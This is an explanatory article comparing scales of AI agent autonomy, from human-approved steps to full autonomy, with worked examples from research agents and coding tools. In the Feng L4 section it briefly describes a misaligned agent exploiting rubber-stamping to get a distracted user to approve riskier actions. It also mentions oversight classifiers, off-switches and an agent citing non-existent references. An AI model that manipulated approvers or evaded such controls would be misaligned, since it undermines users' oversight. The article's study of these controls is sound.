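# Levels of autonomy for AI agents: human approval, execution within limits, and full autonomy

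## What an autonomy level measures

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to take actions, such as editing a file, sending a message or buying a train ticket, whereas a plain chatbot only produces answers. Whoever builds an agent must decide how much it does without asking anyone. Some agents wait for a person to approve every action. Others act alone within fixed limits, such as a spending cap and a list of permitted shops. An agent can also be built to run with nobody involved. A level of autonomy is a grade on a scale that orders these designs from least to most independent.

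Several autonomy scales exist. The best known for AI agents, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A developer might use such a scale to choose how a product should behave, and a company might use one to decide how closely to review an agent before letting staff run it. Both uses depend on people agreeing on what each level means, but the field's vocabulary is still unsettled.

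### Agents, tools and users

The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which a large language model (the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT) directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent object that the same label can cover a program that calls a tool, a program that works through a long objective alone and a program that changes its behaviour over time, although these need quite different tests. They also cite evidence of confusion among ordinary users. In a study by Shome and colleagues (2026), some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it an instruction because they could not tell how far it would go.

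OpenAI's wording makes independence part of being an agent, which is a drawback for anyone building a scale of autonomy. An agent that asks before every click hardly accomplishes anything independently, so it barely counts as an agent, and the bottom of the scale is empty. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. They then narrow this to software, defining an agent as a compound system that contains one or more AI models, operates in an environment and takes actions there. This definition leaves open how much the agent does alone, as a scale of autonomy requires.

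The environment is whatever the agent can observe and change. In Feng and colleagues' running example, it is an ordinary computer with a file system, a browser and a terminal, and the user works on the same machine. Tools are the software through which the agent acts on that environment. The example agent has four tools, which let it navigate the screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. Removing a tool rules out a whole class of actions, however capable the model is.

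Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. If someone asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a second agent with specialist medical knowledge, the person is the chatbot's user and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent does not become the chatbot's user by asking it a clarifying question, because the medical agent did not start the exchange.

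This definition suits systems made of many agents, but it is based on user involvement, which is the same as human involvement only when the user is human. An agent that consults its user at every step therefore counts as having little autonomy even if the user is another program and no person sees the exchange.

### Capability, agency and autonomy

Much of the confusion about levels comes from three words that people use almost interchangeably.

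*Capability* is how well an agent can do tasks when it tries. Developers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. OSWorld, a benchmark that Feng and colleagues mention, has 369 tasks of the sort people do on an office computer.

Feng and colleagues use *agency* to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. It depends heavily on the agent's tools and access. They acknowledge that some people doubt whether software can have real intentions, and they use "intention" loosely, for whatever gives rise to an action.

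*Autonomy* is the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement. Feng and colleagues adapted this definition from one in robotics, where autonomy means the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. They added the reference to design because their main argument is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy rather than getting it as a by-product of a better model. User involvement can range from controlling every step to glancing at a log.

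Two examples from the same essay show that an agent with less agency can have more autonomy. The first agent can only call a calculator and has no access to the web or files, so its agency is low. But its autonomy is high because it runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of calculations without supervision. The second agent has more agency because it can use many tools, but less autonomy because it keeps asking its user for feedback on what to do next.

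Capability can change without affecting either of these. If the calculator agent picks the wrong operation once in every fifty sums, and its developers fix this by switching to a better model, the agent becomes more capable but still has one tool and no supervision. Feng and colleagues argue that a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They accept, however, that capability and environment influence autonomy. People would probably not leave an agent unattended if it failed most of its tasks without help.

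The distinction between agency and autonomy matters because it gives a worried developer two things to adjust. The developer can reduce the well-equipped agent's agency by taking away its web access, but then it can no longer do any work that needs the web. Making the agent ask more often reduces its autonomy instead, but takes up more of the user's time.

Other papers define autonomy and agency differently. In *INSYTE*, a framework for classifying AI systems, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to accomplish objectives independently of human operational control. They define agency as the same capacity applied to complex objectives in complex environments, so it is a more demanding form of autonomy rather than a separate property. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance and list it as one of five dimensions of "agenticness".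 The other four are interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time.

Design and capacity definitions of autonomy give different results for an agent that could finish its work alone but that its developers have set to ask anyway. Feng and colleagues would rate its autonomy low. The capacity definitions, taken literally, would rate it high, because the agent has the ability whether or not anyone uses it. The design definition seems more useful for someone choosing or configuring a product, because a developer can decide on a setting and a customer can ask about it. Someone who worries that an agent will skip the questions its developers meant it to ask has more reason to care about capacity.

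### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A second set of terms, which engineers used long before language models, describes the person's role. For example, an agent that pays a household's bills can read the inbox where the bills arrive and send money from the bank account.

With a *human in the loop*, the agent prepares each payment but sends it only if the householder checks the payee and amount and approves. With a *human on the loop*, the agent pays bills as they fall due, while the householder can watch a list of upcoming payments and stop any of them. With the *human out of the loop*, the agent pays with nobody watching, and the householder may find a mistake later on a bank statement, after the money has gone.

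*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), presents a method for sorting a company's agents by risk. It scores autonomy in almost the same steps. Agents that require a human in the loop for every action get the lowest score, agents that act while a human can intervene get the middle score, and agents that run with no real-time oversight get the highest.

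The three versions of the household have the same agent, account and inbox, but differ in what happens when the householder does nothing. A householder in the loop has to approve a payment before the bill is paid, while a payment goes through on the loop unless the householder stops it. On-the-loop oversight therefore depends on timing in a way that advance approval does not. If the list shows a payment for only two seconds before the bank executes it, the householder has the right to intervene but no realistic chance of doing so, and is effectively out of the loop.

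People on the loop can also have very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation had created more and more jobs like this over the preceding 15 years.

These labels fit individual actions better than whole agents, because one agent can handle some actions differently from others. The bill-paying agent might ask its owner before making any payment above 500 euros, but make smaller payments and notify the owner. The owner is then in the loop for the rent and on the loop for the phone bill.

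### Where graded scales came from

Three positions are too coarse for many engineering decisions, and people who design automated machinery have long used finer scales. Porter and colleagues trace the earliest to factory automation in the 1950s. The scale that later authors cite most often comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts, such as a mechanical arm, that a person works from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank were interested in finding, recovering and handling objects under water, and particularly in "supervisory control", where a person gives instructions to a partly autonomous machine, watches it and steps in when necessary. This was an attractive compromise under water because divers could not safely go much deeper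 and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do unfamiliar jobs alone.

Their scale has ten levels, running from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. Three of them, in plain words, give the idea:

- At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves.
- At level 6 the computer chooses an action and gives the human a limited time to veto it, then goes ahead.
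- At level 10 the computer decides and acts on its own, without regard to the human.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 takes the human from in the loop to on the loop, and requires no extra skill from the computer. Between levels 6 and 10, the main change is how much the computer tells the human after it has acted. So even this early scale combines two separate questions in one ranking, whether a person can stop an action and whether they hear about it afterwards.

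Sheridan himself helped to divide the single scale by function. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) graded automation separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. This choice mattered to them partly because automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them.

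The household agent shows the benefit of grading the four functions separately. Collecting bills from the inbox is acquiring information. Noticing that the electricity bill is double last winter's is analysis. Choosing whether to pay or dispute it is a decision, and sending the money is an action. A sensible household might fully automate the collecting and comparing, keep the decision about odd bills for itself, and let the agent send the money once somebody has decided. That agent has a high grade for three functions and a low one for deciding. A single number for it would have to be one of the four grades or a blend of them, and a reader could not tell from that number how much each function is automated. Air traffic management later adopted the idea. Porter and colleagues describe a European programme, SESAR, whose taxonomy assigns numbered levels to each function.

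### What the number counts

Most scales still give one number, but they do not all measure the same thing. Porter and colleagues reviewed scales from shipping, medicine, mining, farming and other fields. They found that all the scales that use a single line track progressive independence from a human operator, but define independence differently. Some base the level on whether a system can decide and act without intervention, others on how little is left for the human to do, such as only taking over in an emergency, and others on how long the system can keep going alone.

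In everyday speech, any of several changes would make the bill-paying agent "more autonomous". Its owner could reduce human involvement by switching off the approval request. Its developer could increase what the agent can do by adding a tool for opening savings accounts, or a better model that can handle bills in foreign languages. The owner could also loosen a limit on what the agent may do by raising the cap on a single payment from 500 euros to 5,000. Each change can be made without the others, and they carry different risks. For example, an agent that pays without approval is less risky if it can pay only three named companies than if it can pay anyone.

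Feng and colleagues measure the user's involvement. Liu and colleagues try to cover more by scoring twelve dimensions. Autonomy is one of them, and others include action authority (from read-only access to executing full transactions), system reach (from a single internal system to other organisations' systems) and reversibility (whether anyone can undo what the agent has done). They combine the scores into a risk tier, and a top score on any one dimension puts the agent in the highest tier.

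The rule is deliberately cautious, so that averaging doesn't hide a serious risk. But it can put both agents from Feng and colleagues' essay in the highest tier. The calculator agent falls there because it runs with no real-time oversight, even if it only does arithmetic. The well-equipped agent falls there too if its tools reach other organisations' systems, even though it keeps asking its user what to do. In that case, only the dimension scores distinguish the two agents.

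An autonomy level can measure how much the human is involved, what the machine has the power to do, or how tightly fixed limits restrict that power. A level means little unless its definition specifies which of these it measures.

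## The five levels of Feng, McDonald and Zhang

Feng and colleagues define an agent's level of autonomy by the role the user plays while the agent works. The five roles range from a user who does most of the work to one who can only watch. Other scales use the same numbers for different things, so "Feng L3" is a safer label than "level 3".

Feng and colleagues follow one agent through all five levels to show that the level can change while everything else stays the same. It is the agent with four tools on an ordinary computer, and its model is about as good as OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, a 2025 model that can operate graphical interfaces. At every level, the user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The levels differ in who decides what to read, which research questions to pursue, which data to trust and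 what the finished report should look like. Feng and colleagues offer the five scenarios as sketches of what an agent might do, not as recommended designs.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | When the agent turns to the user | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng L1 | Operator | The user | Before any action the user has not asked for | Direct the whole job |
| Feng L2 | Collaborator | Both | Often, while both work | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
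| Feng L3 | Consultant | The agent, with feedback | When it needs expertise, preferences or help | Comment, pause, request changes |
| Feng L4 | Approver | The agent | When it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approve, reject, supply passwords |
| Feng L5 | Observer | The agent | Never | Read logs, switch the agent off |

### Feng L1: the user as operator

At Feng L1 the user plans the work and does much of it, while the agent waits in the background to help. Companies often sell such products as "copilots". In the example, the user has to break the question into smaller jobs alone. When they open a search engine, the agent suggests queries. When they find a report, they press a button to get a summary, and when they highlight a concept, the agent looks for related literature. Later they download datasets and open a code editor to chart them, and the agent offers to finish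 lines of code.

This agent may be able to plan the whole project, but its developers designed it to leave planning to the user. It acts only when the user calls on it, and it waits for approval before carrying out any idea it volunteers. Feng and colleagues think this suits people learning a skill, and expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences or someone has to answer for the result. They placed three products at this level, as they stood in June 2025: ChatGPT Canvas, an editor that a person shares with OpenAI's chatbot; Microsoft Copilot; and IdeaSynth, a tool for developing research ideas.

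They leave two design problems open. Long-term planning belongs to the user at this level, but any agent needs to do some short-term planning, and the boundary between the two is unclear. Even writing a summary means deciding what to leave out. The agent also has to notice when a step depends on the user's judgement, such as deciding which of two data sources is more reliable, and stop there.

### Feng L2: the user as collaborator

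At Feng L2 the user and the agent plan together and divide the work. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, changing, deleting or adding steps. In the example, the user gives the agent the reading and summarising but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. They then work in parallel. When the agent runs into a paywall, it tells the user, who decides that it can skip the article. Both put their findings into a shared document, where the user can rewrite anything the agent has written. If the agent gets stuck in an endless search for papers, or cites references that don't exist, the user can take over and finish the job.

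Feng and colleagues consider two controls essential at this level: a way to pass control back and forth, and a shared view of progress. The user and agent communicate more than at any other level, so a clumsy interface does more damage. The agent may also be busy with a long job when the user wants it. But it can handle longer and more complicated work than a Feng L1 agent, and the user can still keep tasks that the agent does badly or that the user wants to practise.

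The examples from 2025 are OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, and Cocoa and Co-Gym, two research systems in which people and agents work together. Operator's name is confusing because on this scale the "operator" is the user of a Feng L1 agent.

One open question is how users learn what to delegate, since new users don't know what the agent is good at and will probably divide the work badly at first. Another is how the agent should respond when the user asks to take over or edits its work.

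### Feng L3: the user as consultant

At Feng L3, the agent plans and carries out most of the work over long stretches, and the user advises it. In the example, the agent proposes four stages: a broad review of the literature, closer reading of a few works, research questions based on that reading, and a search for data that could answer them. The user would rather see the research questions before considering data, so they tell the agent, which writes a new plan without the last stage. At Feng L2, the user would delete that stage themselves.

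As it works, the agent asks the user which areas deserve deeper reading and whether its references are reliable. The user can comment on the running document, pause the agent, ask for changes to earlier work and have it repeat a step. These interactions require more than a yes-or-no button, so Feng and colleagues make an interface for detailed feedback the essential control.

They placed Google's Gemini Deep Research, which writes research reports, at this level, along with two agents that write software, Replit Agent and GitHub's Copilot agent. Microsoft owns GitHub, so the Copilot brand covers products at both Feng L1 and Feng L3.

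The open questions are mostly about how the agent should consult the user. It has to decide when to ask, because the same person may give a different answer early in a project than late in it. It also has to know what the user can contribute, which might take a training period. In such a period, the user does most of the learning at Feng L2, while the agent does most of it at Feng L3. Another open question is how far the agent should follow through when the user requests a change that forces a series of other changes.

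### Feng L4: the user as approver

A Feng L4 agent plans and acts alone, and contacts its user only over blockers and consequential actions. A blocker is something the agent can't get past by itself, such as a missing password or a failure that halts the work. Before the example agent starts, the user can say which actions will need approval, for instance anything that involves a login screen. This is checkpoint approval, in which a person has to agree only before actions of kinds named in advance. (Under per-step approval, a person has to agree before every action takes effect.)

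The agent then shows its plan only to inform the user, and doesn't ask for comments. It collects websites and scholarly databases, asks for passwords to those that need them, and skips any article it still can't open. It picks its own datasets. When an analysis tool needs an API key (a code that gives one program access to another), the agent asks the user for one. If the user can't provide it, the agent redesigns the analysis to avoid the tool.

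Feng and colleagues recommend this level for work with many small decisions, where a wrong choice does little harm and constant questions would tire the user. They warn that an agent that stores its user's passwords creates a security problem. Their examples are SWE-agent, a research system that fixes software bugs; Devin, a coding agent; and Manus, a general-purpose agent.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang seem more worried in their open questions about this level than in the earlier ones. They ask how to prevent rubber-stamping, in which users approve requests without examining them. They also ask how to detect a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues something its user doesn't want, which might exploit rubber-stamping by gradually getting a distracted user to approve riskier actions. The agent also has to recognise consequential actions that nobody thought to list in advance.

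### Feng L5: the user as observer

Feng and colleagues call an L5 agent fully autonomous, meaning that it runs without user involvement. It needs no help from its user and has no way to accept any. Its developers can still confine it to a simulation or another closed environment.

The example agent drafts a plan and changes it as it reads. It generates research questions, downloads data from government agencies and earlier economics papers, writes code to analyse and chart the data, and rewrites its notes several times until they form a finished report. If it meets an obstacle, it keeps trying solutions or changes its approach. The user can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene, for example to tell the agent that one of its datasets is out of date.

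Feng and colleagues give two examples, both research systems. Voyager plays the computer game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist automates machine-learning research from the idea to the written paper. They suspect that the risks of such agents outweigh the benefits in most cases, although they defend some exceptions. They leave open how to monitor an agent so that a user knows in time that the switch is needed, how to design the switch, and what should happen after somebody uses it.

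### Where one level ends and the next begins

The levels differ in how the user can deal with a mistake. Suppose the agent puts a wrong unemployment figure into the running document. At Feng L2, the user types in the right one. At Feng L3, the user leaves a comment and the agent makes the correction. At Feng L4, the agent has no reason to raise the figure with the user, who will probably find it in the finished report. At Feng L5, the user may spot it in a log but can only shut the agent down, losing the rest of the work along with the mistake.

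Feng L3 and Feng L4 are the hardest levels to tell apart, because agents at both levels plan for themselves and ask the user questions. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent deciding the format of a final report. A Feng L3 agent might ask the user to describe what they most want from the report. A Feng L4 agent chooses a format itself (a casual document with bullet points, key takeaways and references) and asks the user to confirm it. If the user says no, the agent offers other formats to choose from.

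The agents differ in who comes up with the options. Counting interruptions would not show this difference, because each agent has interrupted its user once. A user who would like a one-page memo for their boss can say so at Feng L3, but at Feng L4 they may get one only if the agent comes up with the idea.

However, the example does not quite fit the definition. A Feng L4 agent is supposed to contact its user only to resolve a blocker or get approval for a consequential action, and choosing a report's format is hardly either. Unless the user listed the format in advance as something to approve, the agent is asking the kind of question expected at Feng L3, but asking it the way a Feng L4 agent would, so careful readers could assign it different levels.

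When only the user has the password needed to log in, agents at Feng L2, L3 and L4 may all ask for it, because contact about blockers starts low on the scale and continues up to Feng L4. A password request therefore shows little more than that the agent is not at Feng L5. Other kinds of contact disappear as the level rises, first joint work and then consultation.

Real products are also less tidy than the example. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents from public information and from correspondence with their developers, without testing how they behave. They found that most agents operate across a range of levels:

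- They put ChatGPT Agent, which can act on websites for its user, at Feng L2 to L4. It needs approval for sensitive steps such as checking out of an online shop.
- They put Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, at Feng L4 to L5, the highest rating in the index, because it carries on alone once it has its instructions.
- HubSpot's Breeze, with which businesses build their own agents, gets Feng L1 to L3 while somebody is designing an agent. The finished agent can run at Feng L5, set off automatically by a change in a database.

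The spread can be just as wide within one chat product, where ordinary conversation counts as Feng L1 and a "deep research" mode as Feng L3 to L5. A level therefore seems to describe one way of running a product better than the product as a whole. Staufer and colleagues worry that people used to asking a chatbot questions may not realise when a request will trigger real actions.

### Autonomy as a design decision

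Feng and colleagues make the essay's main argument through its running example. They keep the model, the tools and the computer the same, and describe five agents that differ only in how they deal with the user. If all five are possible, then what an agent can do does not determine its level, which somebody chose and could have chosen differently.

The conclusion that autonomy is a matter of design follows partly from their definition of autonomy as what developers designed. But they also claim that a developer can get a single model to behave reliably at any of the five levels, and that could be false. A sketch can show that such agents are conceivable without showing that anyone can build them.

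Anthropic has since provided a good real example with Claude Code, its agent for writing software. By default, the agent asked its user before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, starting on 14 August. In this mode a classifier, a separate automated check, reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

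Switching approvals from the user to the classifier moves the agent from something close to per-step approval towards Feng L4. The classifier is not a user in Feng and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't issue the request, so the switch reduces user involvement. The switch doesn't require a better model or a new tool for the agent, and a user can reverse it with a keystroke.

Experimenters can do the same thing on purpose. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a study with three versions of an agent that writes messages for people. One version sent a message only after the participant had approved or edited it, one deferred to the participant at critical points, and one sent everything while the participant could only watch.

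In both cases the developers could enforce at least some of the limits in software, for example by not sending a message until somebody clicks. Setting a level by instruction alone appears less dependable. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, ran language-model agents in the beer distribution game, a classroom simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each try to keep down the cost of unsold stock and late orders. They took one company at a time and changed its agent's standing instructions to match five levels, based partly on Feng and colleagues' scale, from leaving every decision to the user to operating fully independently. The other three companies stayed at the middle level. They ran each setting 12 times, for a total of 240 games.

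They scored autonomy from what the agents did:

- The initiative rate, IR, is the share of tasks that the agent created for itself.
- The consultation rate, CR, is the share of tasks on which it consulted the user.
- The autonomy score is w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR), where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.

The scores ran from 0.33 to 0.97, but most were high (mean 0.83). The instructions apparently did not spread the agents along the scale as intended. The scoring may be part of the reason, because each agent began with only three broad goals and a tool for breaking them into smaller tasks, which raises the initiative rate regardless of the instructions about the user. Still, a developer who writes "ask the user first" into a prompt should probably check that the agent does.

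Higher scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, and showed no clear relation to cost for the other two companies. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is independent of capability. Their experiment is weak evidence for that, because they did not compare models of different ability. Their simulated user also approved every request, so consulting it could never improve a decision. The result is, however, evidence against the simpler claim that more autonomy generally improves an agent's performance.

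Choosing a different level doesn't make an action easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts Feng and colleagues' levels, notes that whether an action can be undone depends on the tool and on how hard the action is to reverse in practice, not on who approved it. For example, a user who approves an email to the wrong person still can't unsend it.

### Objection: a weak agent can't usefully run at a high level

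Telling a poor agent to stop asking questions doesn't make it reliable. If the example agent produces a sound report only one time in five, most of its reports at Feng L5 will be bad. On this view, an agent's capability determines its level in practice, and developers have a choice only once the agent is good, because they can easily make a capable agent ask more questions.

Some researchers build this connection into their scales. Lassiter and Bent point out that the autonomy levels of Morris and colleagues (2023) correlate with levels of generality, meaning the range of tasks a system can handle.

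One reply is Feng and colleagues' point that capability matters relative to the task, so even a mediocre agent may handle a simple one. An agent that can't be trusted with an economics report might be good enough to rename a folder of photographs at Feng L5.

An agent's capability limits the level of autonomy that makes sense for a job, but developers still have to choose a level below that limit. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for governance reviews inside a large company, grades capability and permission separately. Agents at its capability level C4 can reason well, plan several steps ahead and coordinate tools, but a company using such a scheme can still give them little freedom.

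There is some evidence that people give agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the increase was smooth across the releases of new models, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than they were getting. This evidence is suggestive at best, because running time isn't the same as a Feng level. An agent can work for 45 minutes on a plan that its user wrote. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in people trusting its agent with longer jobs.

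The objection still partly holds. The same agent can run at several levels of autonomy, but a less capable agent is useful at fewer of them. Feng and colleagues nearly concede this when they propose assigning levels by how much help an agent needs to succeed. An agent with a better model would need less help, and so would get a higher level with no change in its design.

### Objection: the user can change the level

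Developers also cannot control what the user does. An agent may stop and ask for approval as designed, while its user approves everything without looking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats this as a problem for anyone claiming that an agent operates under human approval. If the approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its configured level suggests.

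Users can also change the settings. According to figures Anthropic published with the new default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. At some point, 62% of users had either switched off the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

The level can also go down. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on Anthropic's study, notes that experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often during complex tasks. Someone who follows the work and keeps correcting it is acting as a consultant, even if the agent needed only an approver.

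The natural reply is to distinguish the level the developer designed from the level in effect. Feng and colleagues define the designed level, so users' bad habits don't make their definition wrong. Design also limits what users can do. They can't act as consultants to a Feng L5 agent, because it has no channel for advice, and they can't switch off approvals unless the developer provides a way to do so. Anthropic lets the administrator of a company account set the default mode for everyone or turn off the automatic mode.

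But design can't make users pay attention, and inattention matters more at some levels than at others. If a Feng L1 user stops paying attention, the work stops, because the user was doing the planning. If a Feng L2 user neglects their share of a data analysis, that share obviously doesn't get done. A Feng L4 user can neglect their whole role and still get the report on time, because the agent needs only a few clicks and perhaps a password from them. So the designed level is a fairly good guide to what happens at the bottom of the scale and a worse one at Feng L4, where the user has less to do and the agent has more freedom. For risk assessment, this seems a more serious problem than the one about weak agents.

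The objection also raises the question of who chooses the level. Feng and colleagues mostly write as if the developer does. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), on workers and AI, observes that the person using an agent is not always the one who chose its level, benefits from it or has to answer for what it does. In Breeze, for instance, HubSpot requires approval of actions by default, and the business that builds an agent decides whether to keep that requirement. An employee who works alongside the agent may have had no say in either decision.

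### A hard case: full planning, but a click for every action

Some agents combine features from opposite ends of the scale. Suppose the example agent does all the planning, as at Feng L4, but its developer has added per-step approval. It chooses the research questions, sources and methods, but it can't open a page, save a file or run code until the user clicks "approve". Claude Code's old default was similar, although it required approval only for commands and changes to files.

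This agent could be classed as Feng L1, because Feng and colleagues rate an agent that must always ask first as low in autonomy and list approval before actions among that level's controls. But they also list user-managed planning there, and this user manages none of the planning.

There is also a case for classing this agent as Feng L4, because its user is plainly an approver. Feng and colleagues let the user of a Feng L4 agent decide which actions need approval, and a user who listed every action would have exactly this agent, with no other change to its design. However, a Feng L4 agent is meant to work without involving its user most of the time, while this one needs approval for every action.

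The autonomy score of Trumpler and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, but it shows where the difficulty comes from. The agent creates nearly all its own tasks, so its initiative rate is close to 1, and it consults the user on all of them, so its consultation rate is 1. Its score is therefore about w₁, the weight given to initiative. With equal weights it scores 0.5, but an assessor who cares mainly about initiative could choose weights that raise it to 0.8. The score reflects the assessor's priorities and gives almost no information about the agent. Two separate grades, high for planning and low for acting, would be more informative.

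A user who carefully reads each of 200 approval requests can stop the agent from deleting a file or paying for a dataset. But if the agent decided at the start to study only jobs and wages, the report will have nothing on productivity, and none of the 200 requests would have looked wrong. A Feng L3 user who reviewed the plan once would have been much more likely to notice the omission.

Claude Code users seem to treat plans and permission requests differently. Anthropic found that they rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. The low rate is partly to be expected, since most of those requests were probably for safe, routine commands. Even so, if people mostly push back on plans, an agent that asks for a click before every action but never shows its plan offers only the more tiring kind of control, not the kind its users are more likely to use.

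## How other scales count autonomy, and what a single scale leaves out

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by what its user does. Other researchers grade agents by how much of a program the AI model controls, by the AI's role in the work, or by whether the agent can recognize when a task is beyond its abilities. The same agent can rank at the top of one scale and in the lower half of another.

### Control of the program

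Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, look inside the software. They ask how far a language model determines a program's flow, meaning which instructions the program carries out and in what order. Programmers normally fix this in advance. On their scale, which they adapted from one by Roucher and colleagues (2024), the model takes over more of it with each row:

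| Name | Example code | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Nothing in the flow | The whole flow |
| Router | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | When functions run | How functions work |
| Tool call | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | How functions run | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | Which functions run, when and how | Which functions exist |
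| Fully autonomous agent | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | The whole flow | Nothing in the flow |

Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle its email. As a simple processor, the model summarises a complaint and the program prints the summary. Nothing the model writes affects what the program does next. As a router, the model decides whether the customer is asking for a refund, and an `if`/`else` statement sends the program down one of two paths that a programmer wrote. With a tool call, the model picks a function, such as one that looks up an order, and supplies the details that function needs (its arguments), such as the order number.

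The multi-step agent adds a `while` loop, which keeps the program taking steps until the model marks the job as finished. The shop therefore can't know in advance whether the agent will look up one order or forty. The fully autonomous agent can write and run a function that the shop never had, such as one that recalculates everybody's delivery charges.

The third row is slightly inconsistent. Mitchell and colleagues say people control which functions run, but in their example code the model chooses the tool. Presumably people control only the list of available tools, as in the fourth row, and the real difference between the two rows is the loop.

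This scale is easier to apply than one based on the user's role, because someone who can read the source code can look for the loop, or for the line that runs newly written code, without watching anybody use the product. But only the last code fragment mentions the user, and only as the source of the request. A developer could make the multi-step agent ask permission before every step, and it would still be a multi-step agent. Mitchell and colleagues write that their levels correspond to less input from the user and less code from the developer, which often but not always go together.

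The last row, for fully autonomous agents, is also broader than the definition in Mitchell and colleagues' introduction. The row covers any agent that can create and run new code. Under the definition, the agent must be able to do this "beyond predefined constraints", and Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop such agents. An agent that writes and runs code inside a locked-down environment fits the row but probably not the definition.

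### The part the AI plays

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper on how to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), name their levels after the role of the AI. Level 0 is no AI at all. Above it come five roles:

- A *tool* does the dull parts of a task that a person fully controls, as a grammar checker does.
- A *consultant* does something substantial, such as summarising a set of documents, but only when a person calls on it.
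- A *collaborator* is an equal partner, and the person and the AI coordinate their goals as they go.
- An *expert* leads the work, while the person gives guidance or does some of the smaller jobs.
- An *agent* is fully autonomous.

Morris and colleagues tie these roles to capability, which they grade separately. A general AI system is "Emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person at most mental tasks, and "Competent" if it matches at least the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. For each role, they estimate how capable an AI must be before people are likely to deploy it successfully. They think an Emerging system is enough for the consultant role, while the expert role probably requires Expert AGI and the agent role Exceptional AGI or better.

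In this scheme, greater capability "unlocks" a role, but nobody has to use that role. Morris and colleagues point out that a learner driver may need a car with no automation even when self-driving cars are common. They therefore agree with Feng and colleagues that people choose the level, but they also estimate the highest level that it is sensible to choose.

Morris and colleagues' table describes autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked, but by 2025 people could already use Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that Staufer, Feng and colleagues placed at Feng L4 to L5. Comet's availability doesn't refute the table's estimate, which concerns successful use, but it does mean that a product's autonomy is poor evidence of its ability.

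The top of this scale also differs from Feng L5, because Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI knows when to consult people, whereas a Feng L5 agent has no way to accept help. An assistant that ran someone's affairs alone for a month, then asked before selling their car, could be at the top of this scale but no higher than Feng L4.

### Levels borrowed from cars

Two other scales start from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) levels of driving automation, which run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. At level 2, the car has several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but a driver must be ready to take over. At level 4, the car no longer needs that driver, but it still drives itself only in certain conditions.

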